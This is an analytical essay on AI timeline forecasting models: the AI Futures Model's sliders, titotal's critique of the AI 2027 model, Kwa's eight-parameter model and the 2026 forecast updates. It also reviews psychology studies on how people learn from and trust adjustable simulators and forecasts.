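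Someone else objected that the fact that horizons must become infinite concerns only the measuring scale. It implies nothing about how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, yet the slider lowers that requirement. Lifland answered that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders, and that he saw no reason why another measure would give a predictably higher requirement. His answer is reasonable if the required horizon is right. But if nobody knows what a 130-year horizon would mean, the date when the trend reaches it is weak evidence.

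In response to the exponential case, Kokotajlo thought that anyone who insists on equal doublings must mean something different by "time horizon", since on the natural meaning an AI with any finite horizon is still worse than people at longer tasks. He was therefore unsure whether his other settings should stay where they were. The 2042 result has this problem because it combines equal doublings with a required horizon that Lifland chose while expecting doublings to get shorter. The physicist's position is more consistent, and if he entered his one-month requirement and equal doublings, he would probably get a date close to Lifland's own. A reader can change one belief on the page and keep another that no longer fits it, as with the training requirement and the FLOP gap on takeoffspeeds.com.

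Kwa thought existing evidence already counted against the late dates. If AI help was worth 1.6 times as many engineers at the start of 2026, then on his simplified assumptions AI was doing 37.5% of the work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, the S-curve of automation is steep enough to reach 95% at a time horizon of 14 years, which would rule out most dates after 2045. Lifland was sceptical because they had very little evidence about how much AI was speeding up coders or whether the share follows that curve. Kwa conceded that they needed better data, and both agreed that by the end of 2026, measuring the speed-up directly could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons.

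### Why the slider also lengthened the takeoff

Kwa found that the same slider also changed how long AI took to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years at a setting of 0.90 to more than four years at 1.00. Time horizons are supposed to matter only until the Automated Coder arrives, so he concluded that the slider must be affecting the later stages as well.

A developer guessed that the later start was the only cause, since computing power grows more slowly in the 2040s than around 2030. If so, any other change that delays the Automated Coder to the same date should produce the same takeoff. He tested this with other changes, starting from the site's defaults each time.

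| Change | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling time to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Required horizon to its maximum, slider to 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| The same, and current doubling time to 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

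The prediction held, and it fits with the taste calculation. If AI's taste alone doesn't sustain the acceleration, the length of the takeoff depends heavily on how fast the company gets more chips. By Kwa's approximation, computing power grows almost 18-fold in three years at the rate of the late 2020s, but only about 5-fold at the rate of 2040.

The developer then added a correction: a higher requirement also flattens the S-curve of automation. This changes how efficient AI is at coding tasks when the Automated Coder arrives, which could also affect the takeoff. He guessed that the growth of computing power mattered more but had not checked. His test cannot distinguish between the two explanations because all three inputs affect the rest of the model only through the effective compute requirement. Runs with the same start date therefore have the same requirement and the same S-curve. To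 separate the causes, he would have needed a different test, such as holding the requirement fixed while slowing the growth of chips.

The test shows that these three sliders are interchangeable for everything after the Automated Coder. So two people can disagree about the slider and the current doubling time and still get the same takeoff, which is another case of equifinality. Sometimes METR's data can show which of them is more plausible. The second row's 9.5-month doubling time is slower than METR's long-run trend of about 7 months, so that row reaches 2040 by assuming a rate that conflicts with existing measurements.

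### From the model's dates to the authors' own

Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran the model with their own settings and then adjusted the results to get an all-things-considered forecast.

| Forecast in December 2025 | Model with his settings | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: Automated Coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
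| Lifland: superintelligence within 1 year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: superintelligence within 3 years of it | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder, median | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: AI that matches the top researcher, median | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland's main reason for the later date, according to the AI Futures Project, was that the model might have undiscovered mistakes and omissions. He had some evidence that this adjustment works, since he had also set his forecast later than the team's previous model did, and by the end of 2025 the later date looked more accurate to him. He adjusted somewhat less this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. His other main reason was that the model assumes progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and he thought a data shortage would probably delay things a bit.

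He adjusted the takeoff in the opposite direction, making it faster. Once AI can do research, it could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, none of which the model includes. A company with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He thought undiscovered mistakes were again a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but that these omissions outweighed them.

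Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how much had happened in the previous five. But the model, with his own settings, put a good deal of probability on later dates. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, "mostly just going with what the model says". He then added a year, partly out of the same caution as Lifland's and partly because he was nervous about relying so heavily on one trend. He did this despite having private information that suggested an earlier date, and he expected to move the forecast earlier within one to three months. He also widened the range, giving a 9% chance that things would go crazy by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would be no artificial general intelligence even in 2050.

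This is unusual evidence about whether such models merely return what their makers put in, because Kokotajlo chose the settings, got an answer he did not expect, and changed his mind. But he also helped build the structure, and the project attributes more of its shift since the previous model to better modelling than to new observations. So the correction came from rebuilding the equations rather than from changing their inputs. A reader of the announcement found the result unconvincing for a different reason, asking why anyone else should trust Kokotajlo's intuitions if he lacked confidence in them himself. The reader would have preferred small, dated predictions under each forecaster's name.

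Kokotajlo wrote that he would shorten his timeline if time horizons kept growing at the current pace or if AI revenue quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled. He thought the growth of time horizons would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so at the same rate once it took up most of their training computation.

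### The updates of April and August 2026

Three months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Late 2029 is closer to the 2029 that Kokotajlo's model gave in December than to his adjusted 2030, so comparing mid-2028 with 2030 probably overstates the change.

Some of the change came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of measurements. Using it, the team estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with Lifland's December median of 5.5. Kokotajlo had said in advance that a faster pace would shorten his forecast, and the slowdown he thought likely had not yet come.

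Another part came from Kokotajlo changing his mind about the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, which he cut from three years to one. He could not have based this on measurements, because METR's tasks are far too short to test what an AI with either horizon can do. Kwa had argued in December that three years was too long.

The earlier assumptions allow a rough comparison of the two changes. A horizon that starts at half an hour and first doubles in 5.5 months reaches three years in about 42 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in about 75 months if all doublings take equally long. Shortening the first doubling to 4.25 months cuts those waits by about 10 and 17 months. Lowering the requirement to one year instead cuts them by two and nine months. If Kokotajlo's doubling time changed as much as Lifland's, the data probably moved his date more than his change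 of mind did. Unlike the real model, this calculation ignores the slowing growth of chips and the help from AI. Someone with the December settings could get a better estimate by entering the two changes on the site one at a time.

Data and judgment overlap, though. METR measured the horizons, but the team decided how much of the recent speed-up to treat as lasting, and in December Kokotajlo had a plausible argument that it was temporary.

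By August the dates had hardly moved. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the project's timelines as slightly shorter, with noticeably better modelling and evidence and somewhat more confidence. It describes setting the Automated Coder's requirement from time horizons as the "original" model's method, and its subtitle is "uplift and revenue". Uplift is how much more coders get done with AI, the measure Kwa had pressed for.

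In December, Kokotajlo had wanted to use both uplift studies and revenue. He thought a series of good uplift studies, one every six months, would be a much better trend to extend than time horizons, but no such series existed. Revenue data was already available. The leading AI companies were earning something like $20 billion a year, and if that grew 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Lifland trusted this extrapolation less, because fast-growing companies usually slow down and because the result depends on which companies' revenue one extends.

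The dates stayed close after the method changed, which is mildly reassuring about the time-horizon version. It would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the new inputs.

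## What sliders cannot change: one forecast under three sets of equations

Sliders show how much a forecast depends on the numbers in a model's equations, but not how much it depends on the equations themselves. To find that out, somebody has to write new equations for the same question. Forecasters did this twice after Lifland and Jurkovic published the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in April 2025. The AI Futures Project replaced that model in December, and Thomas Kwa of METR released his eight-parameter model in February 2026.

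| | April 2025 model | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Superhuman coder | Automated Coder | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks |
| What drives research | Labour, sped up by AI | Labour and computing power | Labour and computing power |
| Use of time horizons | They set the date | They set the compute requirement | None |
| Median date | August 2027 | late 2030 | late 2032 |

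The dates for the April model and the AI Futures Model use Lifland's inputs. The superhuman coder milestone is harder than the Automated Coder milestone because, as well as replacing the human coders, the AI must be much faster and cheaper than the best of them.

### The April 2025 model and its critic

The simpler version of the April model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and estimated how long it would take to grow to the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set that length at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. In 45% of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. In another 45%, all doublings took equally long, and in the rest, they got longer. The program then shortened this estimate to allow for AI speeding up research.

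titotal objected most to the shrinking doublings, which left the most likely date in the middle of 2026 even for a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The curve also behaves strangely just before it reaches infinity. At the authors' median settings, AI goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asked what could cause this, since a company can't add much computing power, data or staff in five weeks, and the model counts AI's help with research separately.

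He also argued that more than one curve could fit the historical data. He drew six that arguably fit METR's measurements, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points, and calculated when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

| Assumption | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
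| The April model's shrinking doublings, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Equal doublings at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A different curve that speeds up more gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Equal doublings at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The middle of 2026 has passed, and in August the AI Futures Project was still forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive, so the fastest curves look wrong. A page with sliders for the doubling time and the shrinkage could roughly reproduce four of the six rows. The gentler curve and the one that levels off need different equations.

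titotal found an outright error by running the model backwards. The model represents AI's help as a multiplier on the pace of research, which starts at 1.1 and, with Lifland's inputs, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. In between, the code raised it by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, so halfway there it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. The same rule gives about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI had been slowing research down. Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to the part of the multiplier above 1. That gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, at the halfway point and never falls below 1. A reader who moved the two end values would not have found this mistake, because it was in the path between them.

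### What the authors conceded and what they kept

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique would not significantly move their median, and later added that it plausibly would. The team's full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), reports that correcting the multiplier alone delayed the forecast date by nine months. The team also fixed the other problems that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and a few it had found itself. Together the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

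The team conceded two other points about its presentation. A chart of time horizons it had shared widely did not come from the model and had a bug of its own. The more complex version of the model began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulations used dates the forecasters had adjusted by judgment. The team agreed that the curve fitting had little point and dropped it.

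The team did not accept that the model was bad. People have to make choices that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and the team thinks intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to build a model, but it doesn't help anyone choose among six curves.

The reply about the starting horizon is stronger. The team ties the length of a doubling to how capable AI is, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer first doubling. In the two-input example, lowering today's horizon from 16 hours to 1 hour adds less than 7 months at r = 0.9 if the first doubling still takes 4 months. If the doubling time is instead 4 months when AI reaches 16 hours, the four earlier doublings take 6.1, 5.5, 4.9 and 4.4 months, and the delay is 21 months. With the April model's values, the same rule would push the infinite horizon back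 by about 160 years for a start at 15 nanoseconds. The absurd result came from changing the starting horizon without changing the first doubling time, and a reader given a separate slider for each would not see that the two should change together.

The team kept the shrinking doublings and decided it should have given them more than 45% of the probability, though it admitted that its thinking in April had been underdeveloped. Besides the argument that AI's time horizon must eventually be infinite, it argues that later doublings should need less progress because long tasks depend mostly on planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, while short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge.

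Lifland checked the equation against his own intuition by estimating how hard doublings would be at different horizons, without first working out what his answers would imply for the curve. He expected the speedup to become substantial somewhere between tasks of weeks and tasks of months. The equation makes each doubling easier than the last by the same percentage from the start, so he found it too aggressive at short horizons. He tried other functions but found none that fitted better and was about as simple, so he kept the equation in the AI Futures Model with a median ratio of 0.92. As a result, no setting of the slider on aifuturesmodel.com exactly matches the view of Lifland, who designed it.

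### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project compared its two models using single runs, with every parameter set to its median and the superhuman coder as the milestone. With shrinking doublings, the April model gave January 2027 and the AI Futures Model gave December 2031. With equal doublings, the April model gave September 2028, so the most disputed choice in that model moved its forecast by 20 months. Lifland (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, warns that some of the model outputs he lists differ significantly from the median of the Monte Carlo runs.

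The project split the five-year shift into four parts. The last column applies to a hypothetical playground for the April model, which was released as code and a written explanation.

| Change | Delay | Could a slider have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | about 1 year | Yes |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year | Only if readers could edit the growth figures |
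| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years | No |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to research | about 1 year | No |

More than half of the first year came from one measurement, which showed that time horizons at the 80% success rate had grown more slowly than Lifland's parameters implied. A reader with the new data could have entered it.

Two differences between the models account for the two years from weaker AI help. First, the April model contained an unnoticed assumption that software never gets harder to improve, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast from then on. In the AI Futures Model, a given research effort produces less growth as software improves. At Lifland's median, a one-time doubling of research effort no longer raises the growth rate once software is about 9 times as efficient. Second,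 AI short of a superhuman coder speeds up research less in the AI Futures Model than in the April model. About half of that difference comes from the multiplier error and the rest from a deliberately more cautious rule.

Someone could have produced the same two-year shift by lowering the final multiplier of 8.5. But they would have needed to know about the missing equation to tell how far to lower it, and the new value would have misstated their view of superhuman coders.

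The year attributed to experiments has a similar cause. The April model treated labour as the only input to software research, so a shortage of chips for experiments could not slow that research.

About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations and corrections to the code, though the exact shares would depend on the order in which the team made the changes. Inputs can still matter just as much. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives a median of 2033 for FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed its own estimates to the April forecast, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. In the April model, FutureSearch's inputs gave 2032 and the others' gave 2027 or 2028. The April forecast showed this disagreement on one chart, but the chart could not reveal that the model left out diminishing returns, because all three forecasts used the same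 model.

Access to the code did not solve the problem either. *The practical value of flawed models* had set the probability of shrinking doublings to about zero because the idea looked suspicious, but missed how odd the curve was and many of the other problems titotal found.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa spent about 15 hours building and writing up his smaller model, which consists of three equations:

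yearly change in S = R × S^(1 − β)

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is human labour, and R is the research done in a year. As in the AI Futures Model, β sets how much harder each software improvement is than the last. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which that share is one half. (Kwa writes the third equation as an S-shaped logistic curve, which is the same thing in another form.)

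As in Davidson's model, each task that people still do gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much human labour. At 50% automation that is twice as much, and at 99% it is 100 times as much. The exponent α then reduces the gain. In Kwa's ranges, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a 100-fold increase in labour speeds up research only 1.6-fold to 5-fold.

The parameter v determines how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), and Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The next table starts from 37.5% automation, the middle of his range for January 2026. It assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, which is Kwa's starting rate of 5-fold for software times 2.6-fold for computing power.

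| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 37.5% to 99% | Wait at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 2,100-fold | 3 years |
| 2.85 | about 2 million-fold | 5.7 years |
| 4.2 | about 2 billion-fold | 8.4 years |

The middle row gives late 2031. Kwa's simulations gave a median of late 2032 (the note gives mid-2032 in one place), mostly because he expects computing power to grow more slowly after 2029. By 2035, most simulations had 300 to 3,000 times as much research output as at the start.

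Kwa removed several parts of the AI Futures Model. His model has no time horizons, because software growth is a direct input. AI never does all of the research, and research taste is not a separate skill. Doublings of capability cannot get easier by themselves, and doing more of one task cannot make up at all for doing too little of another. He chose these assumptions to be conservative or simple. One change brings the date forward by letting ever more computing power produce unlimited progress with a fixed number of people, which the AI Futures Model rules out.

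β and 1/v affected the forecast date most. Raising β to 0.9 gave a date in 2034, and the date reached 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. The split between labour and computing power had little effect, because both grow quickly.

### How robust is the date?

Kwa concluded that simplifying the AI Futures Model does not change its results much. After trying several variants, he expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down.

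Some evidence supports this. He removed most of the model's components and still got a date in the early 2030s. A commenter on the METR note then added bottlenecks, expecting them to be crucial because economists generally think they are, but they delayed the date by perhaps two years.

But the agreement holds only for some settings of the AI Futures Model. When Kwa set its slider so that doublings never get easier, its date for the Automated Coder moved to 2049. His own model makes the same assumption, yet it reaches 99% automation in 2032. The dates probably differ because the AI Futures Model extends time horizons to a length of 125 years, while Kwa's model extends the share of research that AI can already do. Someone using only the slider would have concluded that early dates depend on doublings getting easier, which is not true in Kwa's equations.

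Kwa kept the AI Futures Model's equation for software growth, its definition of effective compute and its S-shaped automation curve. His figures for computing power after 2030 approximate that model's, and he took his ranges partly from other timelines models. Neither model has an input for training data. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between models built separately.

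The same commenter found that the shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power determined much of the result. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. If the curve matched Kwa's up to 50% automation, but each step after that took twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute, the wait in the middle row of the table would grow from 5.7 years to 10.8. Kwa's range for January 2026 ends at 50%, so both curves would fit data up to that point equally well. If AI can never do some research tasks and automation stops at 90%, the model never reaches its milestone, and no setting of the eight parameters produces that outcome.

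Lifland thought the model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa replied that his all-things-considered view was more uncertain, but that modellers should not artificially widen their ranges to match such a view. He argued that a mismatch more likely means the model leaves something out, and the modeller has to decide whether adding it is worth the trouble. Another commenter objected that Kwa had treated the 21-year range from one slider as a defect, when a wide range may be correct. This commenter thought that precise models tend to make people overconfident, so it is safer to leave the uncertainty visible in the model. Kwa answered that better data could remove this particular uncertainty, because researchers can measure uplift directly instead of inferring it from time horizons. He said his own figure for current uplift was still a guess.

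He would have liked to test the model on the years before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. New models don't provide an independent check yet. The same people built the AI Futures Project's August model, described in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the model it replaced. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's model of AI speeding up its own development, which METR presented in July 2026, addresses the separate question of whether the feedback could become self-sustaining.

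New measurements could still test the model's starting point. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

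With the middle values in the table, his February model has AI doing about 46% of research tasks by then, which multiplies effective human labour by about 1.8. The slightly higher July figure measures how much more a researcher gets done, whereas the February figure is equivalent to having more researchers, who get in each other's way. The AI Futures Model converts labour to output by taking the square root. By that rule, doubled output would correspond to four times the labour and 75% automation, and the rough date in the middle row would move about a year and a half earlier, to the spring of 2030.

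## What experiments show about people who adjust models themselves

No published study appears to have observed people using takeoffspeeds.com, the GATE playground, aifuturesmodel.com or Cotra's spreadsheet. The evidence on these tools comes from users' own accounts, such as Kokotajlo's instructions for reproducing his view and Kwa's complaint that he had to trust whoever chose the values.

These accounts come from an unusual group. Most of the writers work on AI forecasting, economics or AI safety, and some know the people who built the model. They also wrote afterwards and chose what to mention. Someone who moved one slider and left without learning anything had little reason to write about it.

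Psychologists and education researchers have studied similar behaviour with climate simulators, charts, statistical forecasts and medical tests. None of these studies used a model of AI progress, so how well their findings apply to playgrounds depends on how closely each study's task resembles using one.

### What people learn from climate simulators

The best-studied public simulators are for climate policy. C-ROADS calculates global warming from countries' planned emissions, and its sister program En-ROADS calculates it from policies such as a carbon price. Like an AI playground, each has adjustable inputs and charts that redraw within about a second.

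*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) evaluates an exercise called World Climate. Participants play delegates at the UN climate talks and negotiate pledges, which a facilitator enters into C-ROADS. They see the warming that would result and negotiate again. The study compared survey answers from before and after 39 sessions, which lasted one and a half to three hours and involved 2,042 participants in eight countries.

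The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Survey measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knows the likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understands how CO₂ accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
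| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The third row is the most relevant to playgrounds because it concerns how a system behaves. CO₂ in the atmosphere rises for as long as emissions exceed what plants, soils and oceans remove, just as a bathtub keeps filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Many people believe instead that CO₂ will stop rising once emissions stop rising. In many sessions, the first pledges made emissions peak around 2030–2040 and then fall slightly. Participants expected the CO₂ level to fall too, saw it keep rising on the chart and asked why. A third of them answered the survey question on this correctly before the exercise, and half did afterwards.

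The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the simulator's effect from that of everything else in the session. Participants also heard a talk on climate change, read a briefing and argued with each other for an hour or more. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that the first survey may have primed people, and they suggest comparing the exercise with ordinary lectures. Only 42% of participants returned surveys that the team could use. The results were similar when the team excluded sessions where few people responded, and among the 44% of participants who had to attend for an unrelated course.

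The team also found that people who started with low scores gained much more than people who started with high ones. On the four measures they split this way, effect sizes in the lowest third ran from 0.61 to 0.86, while the highest third fell slightly on all four. They attribute the difference to a ceiling, since someone near the top of the scale has little room to rise. But part of it would probably appear without any exercise, because some people score low or high partly by chance, and their next score tends to be closer to the average. This cannot explain the gain across the whole sample, but the large effects in the lowest third are probably overstated.

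*The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design for En-ROADS, combining the program with a role-play in which participants represent industries and governments. Surveys before and after showed gains in knowledge, and a focus group was enthusiastic. A later evaluation, *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025), notes that little was known about whether such exercises teach people about climate solutions. *New Study*, a summary of the evaluation by Climate Interactive, which develops the simulators, reports over 1,200 participants, some of whom credited the exercise with actions they took months later. People can misjudge why they did something, and Climate Interactive's executive director co-wrote the study.

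### The simulator without the role-play

Someone who opens an AI playground at home has no facilitator and nobody to negotiate with. Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024), in *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection*, came closer to that situation. They recruited 271 students of a German distance-learning university, aged 19 to 63, and analysed the answers of 249. They assigned them at random to four groups, each with eight minutes:

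- One group explored En-ROADS freely.
- Another explored it with extra information about the available settings.
- Another followed step-by-step advice.
- The control group studied two screenshots, one of the default settings and one of settings that limit warming to 1.5 °C.

The three groups with the simulator had to find settings that would keep warming to 1.5 °C by 2100, the same kind of task as Kokotajlo's matching exercise.

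People who used the simulator rated fossil fuel taxes, renewable energy subsidies and energy efficiency lower than the control group did, and carbon pricing and new zero-carbon technology higher. This makes sense, because any single measure in En-ROADS has only a small effect on the temperature. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, though. Seven of the nine tests reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but the smallest p-value was 0.007, and a strict correction for nine tests would require 0.0056. Still, seven is many more than chance alone would usually produce.

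The clearest result was that people who had used En-ROADS agreed much more strongly than the control group that tools like it help them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones. Group membership accounted for 20% of the variation in these answers, and the effect was strongest among those who explored the tool with extra information. But the question was about "tools such as En-roads", which the control group had never used, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

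All four groups gave similar ratings to nine real policy proposals from a UN conference and a German coalition agreement. Their beliefs about climate impacts, their concern and their motivation to act did not differ significantly either. The study could detect only medium-sized effects, so smaller ones may exist. The ratings measured how effective people thought the proposals were, and there was no correct answer to compare them with, so they cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified.

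Eight minutes with the program changed people's opinions about the things it has sliders for and had little visible effect on anything broader, but people's sense of urgency and intent to act rose after World Climate. The difference may be due to the role-play, the longer session, the different program or the lack of a control group.

When asked which factor would matter most by the end of the century, En-ROADS users chose removing CO₂ from the air more often than the control group, although current technology removes very little. Landmann and colleagues suspect that people grew frustrated with settings that barely moved the temperature and put their hopes in something else. They warn that simulators may strengthen false beliefs about factors the simulators leave out. Similarly, a reader who finds that the AI playground GATE predicts enormous growth at every setting might decide that regulation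 or a data shortage will prevent it. Either could be true, but the page would not help the reader judge how large the effect is.

All of these comparisons with climate simulators are also limited by what researchers can test. C-ROADS reproduces the historical record since 1850 and closely matches larger climate models, so researchers can test whether people who use it learn about the climate. They have no similar way to grade answers about when the Automated Coder will arrive, but they could measure whether users learn how the forecasting model behaves.

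### Predicting before looking

World Climate participants noticed the bathtub effect because they had expected something else. *Explaining the Gap* (Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, 2017) tested whether people learn more from a chart if they first predict what it will show. In controlled experiments, some participants predicted the data before seeing it, and some of them then saw their predictions next to the real values. Others explained the data to themselves. Participants who predicted or explained the data recalled and understood it better than a control group that only looked at it, even if they knew little about the subject beforehand.

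The method suits a playground because a reader can predict what a slider will do before moving it. On takeoffspeeds.com, people who had written down what they expected a narrower FLOP gap to do would be more likely to notice that it delays full automation. The experiments don't show that readers would make better forecasts. Kim's participants learned real data, while a reader who remembers a playground's output better has learned only what one model gives for one set of inputs, which could do harm if the model is wrong.

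*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on AI itself. It tested interactive tutorials on topics such as fairness and bias in AI systems, in which users could form a hypothesis, run an experiment and watch what the system did. In a controlled study with 605 participants, the tutorials improved people's knowledge, their ability to apply it to new cases, and their confidence. How much someone engaged with a tutorial did not predict how much they learned, so the number of sliders visitors move would be a poor measure of whether a playground works.

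Some visitors may not change any parameters. Landmann and colleagues cite earlier work on simulations for teaching statistics, in which many people studied the screen carefully but changed nothing unless someone guided them. If playground visitors behave the same way, most of them see only the default results, which in GATE's case its own makers did not believe.

### Trust in a forecast that people can alter

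People often stop using a statistical forecast once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people are more willing to use a forecast they can change. They asked participants to estimate students' scores on a standardised maths test from a few facts about each student, and told them that a statistical model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or only their own, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

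When people had to take the model's forecasts unchanged, about a third of them chose to use the model. About three quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and nearly as many did when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. In a further experiment, a little under half chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could, and the share was similar whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People seemed to want some control over the forecast but to care little about how much. Those who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

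By analogy, people should trust a playground more than a report that gives the same date, and they might trust a playground with five sliders about as much as one with 33. The analogy is loose because Dietvorst's participants adjusted a model's output, while playground users adjust its inputs. Lifland did something closer to the experiment when he turned his model's date into an all-things-considered forecast.

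Whether the extra trust is good depends on how accurate the model is. Participants who could alter the forecasts did better because the model was more accurate than they were and more of them used it. Those who could change forecasts by at most 2 percentiles also kept most of the model's accuracy. Nobody knows whether an AI forecasting model is more accurate than a well-informed reader, since the events it predicts have not happened. Someone who can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder by two decades with one slider might trust the result more for having chosen it, with no guarantee that it is accurate.

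The experiments also measured trust over a short session with quick, checkable tasks. Kwa's experience was different, since he could change every input of the AI Futures Model and still preferred to build a smaller one. He wanted to understand the model, whereas Dietvorst's participants could use theirs without understanding it.

### Checking unwelcome results harder

*Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992) reports three experiments on how people respond to results they don't want. In one, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, believing they would work closely with the one they picked. When one student was unpleasant, participants needed less information to judge him the less intelligent of the two than to judge him the more intelligent.

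In another experiment, participants took an invented medical test, putting saliva on a strip of paper and waiting to see whether it changed colour. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never did. The experimenters told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they lacked a useful enzyme, and told others that it meant they were healthy. Those who got the bad news waited about half a minute longer before accepting that the test had finished. About half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. The bad-news group also rated the test as less accurate and listed more things in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

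The same behaviour would matter a great deal in a playground, where rerunning a calculation takes almost no effort and the reader decides when to stop. Readers can keep adjusting the parameters when they dislike a date and stop as soon as they see one they like. Epoch AI's advice to check GATE's outputs especially when they look unintuitive would add to this imbalance.

But the participants were a small sample of students, and the result concerned their own health. Most people probably care less about whether a model gives 2032 or 2038, though forecasters who have published a date or planned a career around one may care more. People also recheck results that surprise them, even when they have no preference about the outcome. An experiment on playground users would therefore have to separate wanting a result from expecting it, for example by paying some people according to which date comes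 out.

Technical skill might be expected to protect people from this bias. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, reported the opposite. They showed about 1,100 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version the results came from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
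| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash got worse for 25% of the people who used the cream and only 16% of those who did not. The cream can still seem to work, because 223 is the largest number. Most people got this wrong, and those who were good with numbers did better.

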